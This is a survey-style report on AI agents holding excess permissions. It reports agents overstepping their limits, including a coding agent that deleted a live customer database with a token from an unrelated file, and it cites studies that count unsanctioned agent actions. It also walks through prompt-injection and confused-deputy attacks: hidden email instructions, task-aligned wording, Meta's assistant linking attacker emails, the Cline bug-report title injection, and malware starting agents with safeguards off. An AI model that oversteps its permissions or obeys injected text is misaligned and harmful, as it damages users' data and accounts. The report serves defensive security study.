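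Smith (2026) reports a milder case in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*. Christian Posta, a senior technologist at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested. He wasn't sure what else it had changed.

The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in April 2026 was more serious. According to an account published by its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It used a token from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also permitted destructive operations across the account. The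 volume held the live customer database, and deleting it also deleted its backups.

No outsider's text steered the agent. It used the permissions of PocketOS's own account, and Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking a person to confirm it. Railway later recovered the data and changed the interface so that such deletions no longer take effect at once. For PocketOS's purpose, P − T was almost everything the token could do. Crane's staff didn't know the token could delete the company's data, so they had little reason to guard the file that held it closely. The agent's mistake would have been harmless if the token had been limited to web domains, or if a rule had kept the agent from opening unrelated files.

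Anecdotes like these don't show how often agents overstep. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%).

An October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University found a higher rate, according to SmarterArticles. Across thousands of test runs, agents acted outside the authority users had granted in 19.2% of cases. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since each depends on the tasks and on what counted as a violation, and neither measures how often agents overstep in ordinary office use. But they do show that a company can't assume an agent will use a permission only when asked.

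### How many agents have too much access?

Most available figures on how common excess permissions are across companies come from surveys by firms that sell access controls. Teleport published one of the more informative ones in early 2026, a survey of about 200 security and infrastructure leaders. About 70% said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would. Among organisations that described their AI systems as over-privileged, 76% reported a security incident involving AI, compared with 17% of those that said they enforced least privilege.

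The first result is useful, but it measures something different from P − T. An employee's account may be far too broad, so an agent with the same access could still have much more than it needs. The true share of over-permitted agents might therefore be higher than 70%. Respondents may also have been guessing, since few companies keep a list of what each agent's task requires.

The gap between 76% and 17% is large but harder to interpret. Broad permissions probably cause some incidents, as the PocketOS token did. But the same people reported both the permissions and the incidents, and someone who has just dealt with an incident is more likely to conclude that the system had too much access. Companies that enforce least privilege may also be more careful in other ways. Teleport also sells software for limiting access, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

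Default settings are in some ways firmer evidence than opinions. Anyone can compare the policy a toolkit creates with what an agent needs, and every customer who accepts the default gets the same excess permissions. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, AWS has previewed separate identities for individual agents. These could make it easier to compare each agent's permissions with its needs, provided that someone writes down what the agent is for.

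## How can an outsider's text put an agent's permissions to use?

Excess permissions do no harm until something leads the agent to use them. In the PocketOS deletion, the cause was the model's own bad decision. Another possible cause is text written by someone with no permissions in the company's systems.

### Instructions and data in one input

An agent's developer writes instructions for the model, and the software adds the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls, and any emails, web pages or files the agent has opened. The model receives this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but that receiving everything as one sequence keeps them from reliably judging an instruction's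 importance by where it came from. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" in their survey of the field, *LLM agents security duality*.

Simon Willison, a software developer, named the problem prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. A site that builds database commands out of what visitors type can end up running a visitor's text as a command. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs the text. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that language models have a similar cure. Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token and has no such difference for a defence to enforce.

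Developers can still make the attack harder by training the model to put its instructions ahead of any that seem to appear in the data. They can also mark where outside text begins and ends, which Microsoft found helpful, according to David C. But the marks are part of the input too, and the model may still act on the text between them. Filters that look for known attack phrases are weaker, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

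A perfect boundary against outside instructions would also block some that the agent should follow. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe on a website. The agent should use the recipe's oven temperature, even though it is an instruction from a stranger, but should not obey an instruction on the same page to email out the user's data. A defence therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's task, which it can't do just by marking the text as coming from outside.

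### Three patterns of misuse

In pattern A, a user asks an agent with more permissions to do something the user isn't allowed to do. Examples are the employee who asks a company's agent for everyone's salary and the researchers who asked a public AgentCore agent for its credentials. The user can make the request openly, and the company could catch the misuse by checking the request against that user's permissions.

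In pattern B, a third party's text steers an agent that is acting with its user's permissions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month's internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads those instructions and may follow them as if they came from the user. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. As with the assistant that forwards a confidential file, the user's permissions cover everything the agent does.

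In pattern C, one agent passes a request to another, and the limits on the original requester are lost. Suppose a customer service agent asks a finance agent for an invoice. The finance agent recognises the sender as an agent inside the company and uses its own permissions to answer, even though the customer who started the conversation is allowed to see only their own invoices. The request could have come from the customer or from an email that the customer service agent read, so this pattern can extend either of the others. Xu and colleagues list the spread of malicious information between agents as a separate threat. They find that research on such interactions is still largely exploratory, while defences centred on the model itself are well established.

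### What the formal definition covers

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* describes permissions as a set R of pairs. A pair (x, y) is in R if x has permission to access or influence y. When an agent's action accesses some target, the paper calls it a confused deputy attack if

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In the salary example, the target is the personnel database. According to the paper, the agent should have acted with the employee's permissions instead of its own.

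This condition describes pattern A. Like the four conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity*, it is too broad if taken literally. It would also cover an agent that correctly shows employees their own payslips from a database they can't open themselves.

The condition doesn't cover pattern B, because the user does have permission to access the target. The paper defines that case separately, as indirect prompt injection, and requires two things:

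- The model followed an instruction in some input, and at least one source of that input is not an authenticated user or system process.
- The resulting action does not serve the user's task. The paper writes this as Hₐ = 0, where Hₐ is a function that returns 1 if the action serves the task and 0 if it doesn't.

Pattern C fits the confused deputy condition only if "user" still means the person who started the task. If the finance agent receives only the customer service agent's identity with the request, and the customer service agent is allowed to see every invoice, a check based on the condition will pass.

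To apply the definition of pattern A, a company needs the user's identity and a list of permissions, which most companies have. For pattern B, it needs to know which inputs the model acted on and whether the action serves the task. The paper treats both as oracle functions, which are idealised sources of correct answers. Real systems can only approximate them, for example by asking another model to judge.

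Even with perfect oracles, the paper's definition of injection can miss a security violation. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to order ingredients, and text on the recipe page specifies which payment method to use. The paper counts this as a security violation because only the user should make that choice. But paying for the ingredients serves the task, so the example doesn't meet the definition.

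The paper's overall formula for a secure action has the same problem. It allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, but a separate clause already requires every action to serve the task, so the requirement about sources never excludes anything by itself. Another clause, on information flow, could still block the payment in the example if R doesn't let the recipe site supply values to the payment tool. Otherwise, an attacker can change a value the task uses without changing the task itself.

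### Offering a tool and approving a call

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined what happens to such a value after the model produces it. The audit covered three software toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payments company Stripe.

When developers set up an agent, they decide which tools to offer it, such as one that issues refunds. Mellafe Zuvic calls this choice "capability gating", although a tool on a list is not a capability in Hardy's sense. When the model later calls that tool to refund a particular amount to a particular account, something should decide whether to allow it. This second decision is "per-call authorization".

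All three products let developers choose the tools. By default, none of them checks the values in a call against rules about what the agent may do:

- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the input has the right format, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe a call, but the return value of such a function doesn't reliably stop it. They can also require a person's approval, but that is not the default.
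- LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and then runs it with the model's values. If the tool doesn't exist, the software tells the model so and does not treat it as a security event.
- Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and works with an access key that the customer can restrict. Within those limits, it passes on the amount, currency and customer that the model chose.

A format check can't catch a changed payout account, because an attacker's account number has the same format as the merchant's. Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a mock payment system and gave it a tool call that changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed the call, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. Because Mellafe Zuvic wrote the call in advance, the tests show how the software handles a bad call but don't measure how often a model produces one.

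The three products are designed to leave the check to whoever builds the agent, so Mellafe Zuvic doesn't present the results as vulnerabilities in them. The audit covered only fixed versions of public code, so Stripe's servers may run further checks. But if a developer assumes the framework does the check, the model in effect decides both what to do and whether it is allowed.

### How often models produce the bad call

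The same paper summarises sandboxed tests of 27 models. An attack counted as successful if the model attempted an unauthorized call or revealed a planted secret. The mean success rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models, which Mellafe Zuvic considers suitable for high-volume work, and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. Individual rates ranged from zero for the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 1.000 for GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, and both groups included models with high rates.

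Separate tests compared two ways of wording an attack. One was a crude request for the dangerous action, and the other, called "task-aligned", presented the same action as necessary for the user's task.

| Model | Crude wording | Task-aligned wording |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.283 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.000 | 0.571 |
| Mistral Large | 0.027 | 0.459 |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 0.320 | 0.520 |
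| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 0.240 | 0.040 |

Making the request look like part of the job greatly raised the rate for the first three models, and it also makes the attack hard to define. The increase for Latam-GPT in English could be due to chance. Its decrease in Spanish is statistically clearer, but Mellafe Zuvic warns that it may reflect the model's difficulty with the test format.

These rates are a poor guide to current models. Several of the models tested are old, and the tests of wording used one author's attacks, delivered in one way and in a single exchange. The source also gives no confidence interval for the gap between cheaper and flagship models. The finding that will probably last longer is that a model's resistance to crude attacks does little to predict how it handles plausible ones.

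### The ScopeGate check

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that sits between the model and its tools and allows or denies each call. No language model takes part in the decision. ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every check that applies:

1. The tool is on the operator's list.
2. Restricted values, such as the destination account, are on a list of approved values.
3. Any amount of money is an ordinary number between zero and a set ceiling.
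4. A call that changes something has a trusted key that prevents accidental repeats, if the policy requires one.

It denies everything else, including calls that cause an error. The lists have to come from a source the model can't influence, because otherwise the text that corrupted the call could also corrupt the lists.

ScopeGate denied the payout change that LangChain had carried out, because the attacker's account wasn't on the approved list. It also denied all 48 prepared variations, which included lookalike characters and altered tool names. These variations had exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, where the value "not a number" passed the money check because it never counts as greater than the ceiling. Mellafe Zuvic then had GLM-5.2 attack the program for 40 rounds, telling the model the reason for each denial. All 29 of the model's unauthorized attempts failed.

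In a simulated payment service, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini each attempted the attacker's payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. Ten calls is a small sample, though, and a program that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten in about one of every 18 such tests.

Mellafe Zuvic describes ScopeGate as a way to contain the attack rather than cure it. ScopeGate checks only tool calls, so the model still follows the attacker's text and can still give the user false information. It is useful against pattern B because it can give the agent narrower permissions than its user has, which a check of the user's own permissions can't do. But the operator has to know the acceptable values in advance, which is easy for a merchant's payout account and much harder for an assistant that writes to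 new people every day. An undeserved refund would also pass if it went to an approved account and stayed under the ceiling.

The design helps less with pattern A. The published algorithm uses the conversation's context only for the key that prevents repeats, and it doesn't use the user's identity. ScopeGate would therefore treat two users differently only if the operator gave it a separate policy for each.

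### Injection rates in the newest models

Developers report much lower rates for recent models, at least against known attacks. The Fable 5.1 card, dated September 1, 2026, gives results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark's 1,804 attacks, which span 37 scenarios, came from public competitions and were chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

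Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security, so the card includes a second test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios. The attacker then had 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models.

| Model | Known attacks, 1 attempt | Known attacks, 15 attempts | Trained attacker, successful attempts | Trained attacker, scenarios broken |
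|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best against known attacks but much worse than Opus 5 against the trained attacker. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, did better than either against the trained attacker, which succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and broke 7 scenarios. A more capable model is evidently not always harder to steer. Anthropic can also add probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Probes reduced the trained attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 to 2.05% of attempts, but the attacker still broke 18 scenarios.

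Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection with each attempt. However, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, trying each only once. If each agent independently had a 0.1% chance of following the hidden text, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 63%.

Resistance also depends on how the text arrives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test reported. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that its resistance got worse for text that staff paste in. Pasted text is part of the user's own message, so the model may have little evidence that a stranger wrote it.

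OpenAI's figures show a similar difference. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive through outside content. Almost 3% of the indirect attacks, the kind relevant to pattern B, therefore succeeded. These figures aren't comparable with Gray Swan's results because the tests differ.

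Cheaper models may be catching up at ignoring hidden commands. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5. However, *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider during long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, but long tasks are closer to what companies want agents to do.

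### What an attacker needs to steal data

Not every successful injection leads to a loss. Willison argues that an agent is open to data theft when it has all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can control, and a way to send information out. An email account can provide all three, since it holds private messages, accepts messages from anyone and can send them. An agent can also send data out by loading an image from an attacker's website, with the data included in the image's address.

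The combination can arise without anyone planning it. Willison criticises MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources, because each tool may look safe alone while the set has all three properties. A company that sells one of the tools can't prevent this.

The practical advice is to remove one of the three, and the outgoing route is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached ordinary accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, approves of it because the restrictions don't depend on a model's judgment. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still affect ChatGPT's answers in this mode.

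Willison's condition covers only data theft. An agent that can delete records or pay invoices can do serious damage without sending out any private data. At Tymshare, for example, blocking internet access would not have protected the billing file.

### Can training be enough?

Most of these precautions would be unnecessary if models became good enough at ignoring injected text. The best evidence that they might comes from tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in "auto mode", which lets it work without asking for approval at each step. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Willison reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. An Anthropic employee wrote that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

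The test covered auto mode, which combines the model with probes on incoming text and a classifier, a separate model that blocks tool calls it considers dangerous. The result therefore doesn't show the effect of training alone, but it suggests that several imperfect learned defences can work well together.

They may also work better than people. In a related study, 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous action during a session, and only 13.6% refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those actions and let the other 11% through. These results are evidence against relying on human approval, the main safeguard that LangChain and LlamaIndex leave to developers.

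Willison would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for Claude Code users but wants more independent confirmation. One of his worries is a malicious package whose instructions present installing it as a normal step before running a project's tests. Installing packages is routine for a coding agent, so here too the action fits the task and only one value is wrong. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could recognise the attack.

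He also argues that even 99% protection is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. This argument is convincing when a single successful attack would be disastrous. For a low-stakes agent with few permissions, a company might reasonably accept a small failure rate, as it does with human error.

David C similarly argues that, because models are inherently confusable, a company should assume some injections will succeed and plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack.

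Willison's most specific proposal, which came out of an online discussion with Baibhav Bista, is that a model's permissions should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A model reading a stranger's email would then have no access to privileged tools, however persuasive the email was. This rule would stop pattern B almost completely, but an assistant that had read the email also couldn't file it or add a meeting to the calendar. To keep those functions, developers have to separate the part that reads outside text from the part that chooses actions, as some capability-based designs do.

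## Which real attacks have misused an agent's permissions?

Since mid-2025, attackers have repeatedly hit products that contain agents, and the affected companies have confirmed the main facts. The agent's role in these attacks varied a lot, though press reports tend to describe them all as attacks through AI. In some cases, the agent is a confused deputy. In others, the attacker's code is already running on the victim's computer and starts the victim's agent as a convenient tool. An attacker may also steal a token that belongs to an AI product and use it directly, which is credential theft and would work just as well against a product without AI.

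The type of attack affects which defences are useful. For example, checking the values in an agent's tool calls can stop a confused deputy attack, but not an attacker who uses a stolen token from another computer.

### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could reset passwords, change profile and privacy settings, and report scams or impersonators (Meta, 2026). Most of these actions were available on Facebook first, with Instagram to follow. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in to either service, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada.

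Any support tool that helps locked-out users needs permission to change accounts, but those users can't prove who they are by logging in. Until they prove it some other way, the system has to treat them as having no rights over the account. Almost everything the tool can do for them is therefore something they couldn't do themselves.

The attack became widely known on May 31. According to Krebs on Security (2026), pro-Iranian hackers posted a video on Telegram that showed how it worked. The attacker used a VPN to make their connection appear to come from near the account owner's home. They started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant, and asked it to link the account to an email address they controlled. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the attacker set a new password.

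Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) explains that the VPN kept Instagram's security systems from raising an alarm. In its March announcement, Meta had described another AI system that stopped an account takeover partly because the login came from a new location. Using a VPN to imitate the owner's location removes that clue. The method otherwise involved very little trickery, and Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection.

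404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* first reported the attacks. It named the accounts of the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The hackers briefly covered the White House and Space Force accounts with pro-Iranian images. They also said they had taken short account names with a combined resale value of over $500,000. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, reported that someone had changed her password too. Meta confirmed the flaw but did not name any accounts in its notification letter, so the evidence linking these takeovers to the assistant is mostly their timing and the hackers' claims.

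The best figure for the scale comes from the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), where Meta reported 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. According to the listing, the breach began on April 17, Meta discovered it on May 31, and Meta notified users on June 19. It is unclear from the listing whether the total is worldwide. this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* put the number at "at least" 20,225, but Meta's letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), suggests the total is a maximum. Meta counted 37 users in Nebraska and called that number an upper bound because the accounts' real owners may have made some of the resets.

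The start date is less certain. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Telegram messages seen by 404 Media suggested the flaw had existed for several months. The Maine listing implies about six weeks.

Someone who took over an account could have read its private messages and seen the owner's date of birth and contact details. Meta wrote that it did not know what information, if any, the attackers had accessed. Accounts with two-factor authentication were protected, and the hackers said their method failed on them.

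Meta switched off the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the reset links the tool had already sent. It then required the owners of affected accounts to pass a security check before logging in again. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* cites reports that attacks continued after the company announced a fix. Before relaunching the tool, Meta planned to make the system compare any email address a requester gave with the one on file. It also began reviewing similar recovery procedures on its other platforms.

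### Was the assistant a confused deputy?

In its filings in Maine and Nebraska, Meta said that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". The company blamed a bug in a separate code path, which failed to check that the email address the requester gave belonged to the account. Malwarebytes calls the assistant a confused deputy because it could change accounts but Meta hadn't set it up to verify who was asking.

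These explanations are compatible. The Tymshare compiler also did what its programmers had written, and it was still a confused deputy. The missing check that Meta identified explains why the attack needed so little persuasion. If the code behind the assistant accepts any address, a polite request is enough, and even a model that is better at detecting manipulation may not flag it.

The missing comparison between two email addresses was dangerous only because the system could reset the password of any account it served. The system was a confused deputy because it used that permission for a stranger, who supplied both the account name and the address for the reset link. This is also why a small bug could affect thousands of accounts.

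There is no good reason to leave verifying owners to a language model, because ordinary code can compare two addresses correctly every time. Quarkslab fixed its medical assistant similarly, by having the tool check the patient number. Malwarebytes is less convincing when it suggests that someone should have taught the chatbot to verify owners.

In the hackers' video, the assistant links a new address and sends it a code, while in its letter Meta describes a reset link going to an address that was not on the account. These may be two descriptions of the same procedure. In both versions, the system should have refused because the address was new.

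Some people are locked out because they have lost access to their old email, so if Meta's planned check lets reset links go only to the address on file, the company will need another way to identify them. An ordinary web form with the same bug would have been just as open to abuse, so the case provides little evidence about how easily models can be fooled.

### Amazon Q and Nx

In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to the extension that runs Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, inside the code editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces this to a token in the extension's build system that had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker used the token to change the extension's public source code, and version 1.84.0 automatically included the change.

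The added code was designed to start a separate command-line version of the Q agent whenever a developer opened the extension, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*. The agent would have run with the developer's permissions. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the instructions were meant to make the agent delete the developer's files and cloud resources. The instructions never reached the agent because the attacker had made a syntax error.

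AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. In its first bulletin, on July 23, AWS said only that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change. Two days later it acknowledged that the malicious code had been distributed to customers. The company's release process had let the code through, and it was luck that a syntax error prevented harm.

A more successful attack followed in August. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, with about 4 million downloads a week according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025). Google's open-source security team attributes the attack to a flaw in one of the project's automated jobs on GitHub, in a record republished by GCVE (2025). The flaw let attackers run their own code and steal a token for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On August 26, they used the token to publish malicious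 versions of Nx. Upwind's *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c* estimates that developers were exposed for just over five hours before npm removed those versions.

Installing one of these versions ran a script on the developer's computer. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) describes how the script collected credentials and posted them to GitHub under the developer's own account. The script also looked for AI tools to help it find credentials. Snyk found that it tried Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q, starting each with its safeguards turned off.

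Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that the attackers stole thousands of developers' credentials across the whole attack, not just through the agents. A second wave using the stolen credentials began on August 28. StepSecurity called the Nx attack the first known case of malware using developers' AI tools, although the attacker in the Amazon Q case had tried much the same thing a month earlier.

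In both cases, the attacker's code was already running under the developer's account before it called an agent. It could open any file the agent could open, so the agent gave it no new permissions. But an agent could make the search more flexible, because developers keep passwords and keys in many places, and a model can look for them without the attacker listing every location in advance.

The malware got its permissions before it started the agent, because a package's installation script normally runs with all the permissions of the developer's account. This is ambient authority, a problem that existed long before agents did. The agent's approval prompts gave little protection, because the malware could start the agent with them switched off. The agent's software had no way to check whether a request came from the developer or from another program running on the developer's account.

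### Salesloft Drift

The Drift attack is the clearest case of plain credential theft. Drift is an AI chat product from Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Customers could connect Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and Drift held tokens for those connections.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes the attack. Between August 8 and August 18, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce systems, then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. The attacker also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

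The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on August 20, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store while the investigation continued.

CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent" in its headline. The tokens did belong to an AI product, but according to Larsen and colleagues, the attacker used them to send database queries directly and did not persuade Drift's chat agent to do anything. Better resistance to prompt injection therefore wouldn't have helped.

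The case still matters to companies that use agents because it shows what a thief can do with a product's stored tokens. Salesforce received valid tokens and returned the data they allowed, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Drift's tokens gave access to support cases, customer accounts, sales opportunities and user records, so tokens with narrower permissions would have reduced the loss.

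### Cline

The attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, is harder to classify because it probably began with a confused deputy and ended with a stolen token.

On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers added a Claude-based agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by submitting a report. The report's title became part of the model's input, and the agent could run commands, so someone could put instructions in a title and have the agent carry them out on the computer that ran Cline's automated jobs.

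The agent had modest GitHub permissions, which let it read the project's code and write to bug reports. But its job shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. Code running in the bug-report job could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job would later run them with access to the publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish the versions that ordinary users install. As in the Rogue Agent case, it was hard to tell from the list of permissions what someone could do with them.

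In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) says he reported the flaw to Cline on January 1 and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within about half an hour. Somebody else had probably used the flaw by then. Khan had noticed suspicious failures in the nightly job between January 31 and February 3, but he wasn't sure how the intruder had got in.

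Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found stronger evidence in a public archive of GitHub activity. On January 28, an unknown user submitted a bug report to Cline with a prompt injection in its title. The injection's wording closely followed tests that Khan had run in a public copy of the project. About five minutes later, the user closed the report and changed the title to something harmless. The archived title proves that someone attempted the injection, but not that the agent followed the injected instructions. Together with the later failures and the stolen token, though, it makes the injection the most likely route of attack.

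While replacing its credentials after Khan's disclosure, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active, a mistake unrelated to AI. The npm page it used to check the result showed no active tokens. On February 10, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials, and Khan told Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all its credentials.

On February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The version was available for about eight hours, and StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The release did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors (The Hacker News, 2026).

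Cline released a clean version and cancelled the right token. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) adds that the project's build job now proves its identity to npm when publishing. Cline had already stopped its publishing jobs from using the shared cache. Khan had also recommended removing the bug-report agent's ability to run commands and edit files, which it didn't need for sorting reports.

Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a researcher looking for flaws to report, partly because OpenClaw is not malware and the rest of the release was unchanged. The intruder still installed software on other people's computers without permission, and a less restrained attacker could have used the same token to publish malware.

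### How often does this happen?

These five cases are too few to show how often such attacks happen, and they aren't a random sample. An attacker apparently got an AI tool to use permissions the attacker lacked in only two of them, Meta and Cline. Both became public because the attackers did something conspicuous. In the Meta case, they shared a video and defaced well-known Instagram pages, and in the Cline case, the intruder published a package that anyone could inspect. Someone who used an agent to read one executive's mail would have good reason to hide it, so attacks like that are less likely to become public.

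Companies also have trouble recognising this kind of misuse in their own records. Meta took 44 days to discover the attacks, according to the dates in the Maine listing. Even then, it could give only an upper bound on the number of victims, because a password reset made through the tool could look the same whether a thief or the real owner requested it.

The Cline records show a similar gap. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the altered package 14 minutes after its release, based on the time in a report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. By then, almost three weeks had passed since the bug report that probably let the intruder in. During that time, Cline checked its past releases, found nothing wrong and told Khan that users didn't need to do anything.

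Misuse of stolen tokens can be easier to trace than misuse of an agent. In the Drift case, the attacker deleted some records of the queries, but the main logs survived. Google could tell companies which network addresses and programs to look for because the attacker had connected from outside Drift. If the attacker had steered the chat agent instead, the queries would have come from Drift's usual systems. Confused deputy attacks are therefore probably underrepresented among confirmed cases, compared with credential thefts.

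Public incident databases can overcount real attacks. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a monitor that uses AI to write its descriptions, covers flaws that the company Capsule Security discovered in Microsoft and Salesforce products. It classifies them as vulnerabilities "exploited in practice". A count of such entries would mix researchers' findings with real attacks.

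The size of the problem also depends on what one counts. Meta's case involved one flaw but up to 20,225 accounts. Drift involved one set of stolen tokens and more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Cline's 4,000 downloads may include automated systems and repeated installations. Estimating the risk per agent from these figures would require knowing how many agents with similar permissions were running and how many attacks went unnoticed.

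Better logs could help uncover attacks that go unnoticed. They would need to show who started a task and which outside text the model had read before it acted. A record of the action alone isn't enough, because agents legitimately reset passwords and forward files every day. Even with better logs, investigators would often have to infer which text caused the action.

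## What have security researchers demonstrated against working products?

Cline's investigators had to infer what its agent had read and done, but researchers who attack their own test accounts write the hostile text, own the data and can record every tool call. Such researchers published six notable demonstrations against commercial products between May 2025 and July 2026.

### Supabase and the account that bypassed the rules

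Supabase hosts databases for software developers. Many of these developers rely on row-level security, a set of database rules that control which rows each role may read or change. In a support system, such rules can limit each customer to their own tickets. Supabase also publishes an MCP server that lets an agent query the database.

In mid-2025, researchers at General Analysis built a support system on Supabase and attacked it with a ticket. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes their main finding, which is that the agent connected through a "service role" that bypasses row-level security. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, from a company that sells access controls for agents, sets out what each party could do:

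- The customer could open a ticket and add messages to it.
- A support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables.
- The developer's agent, working in the code editor Cursor, could run any query on any table.

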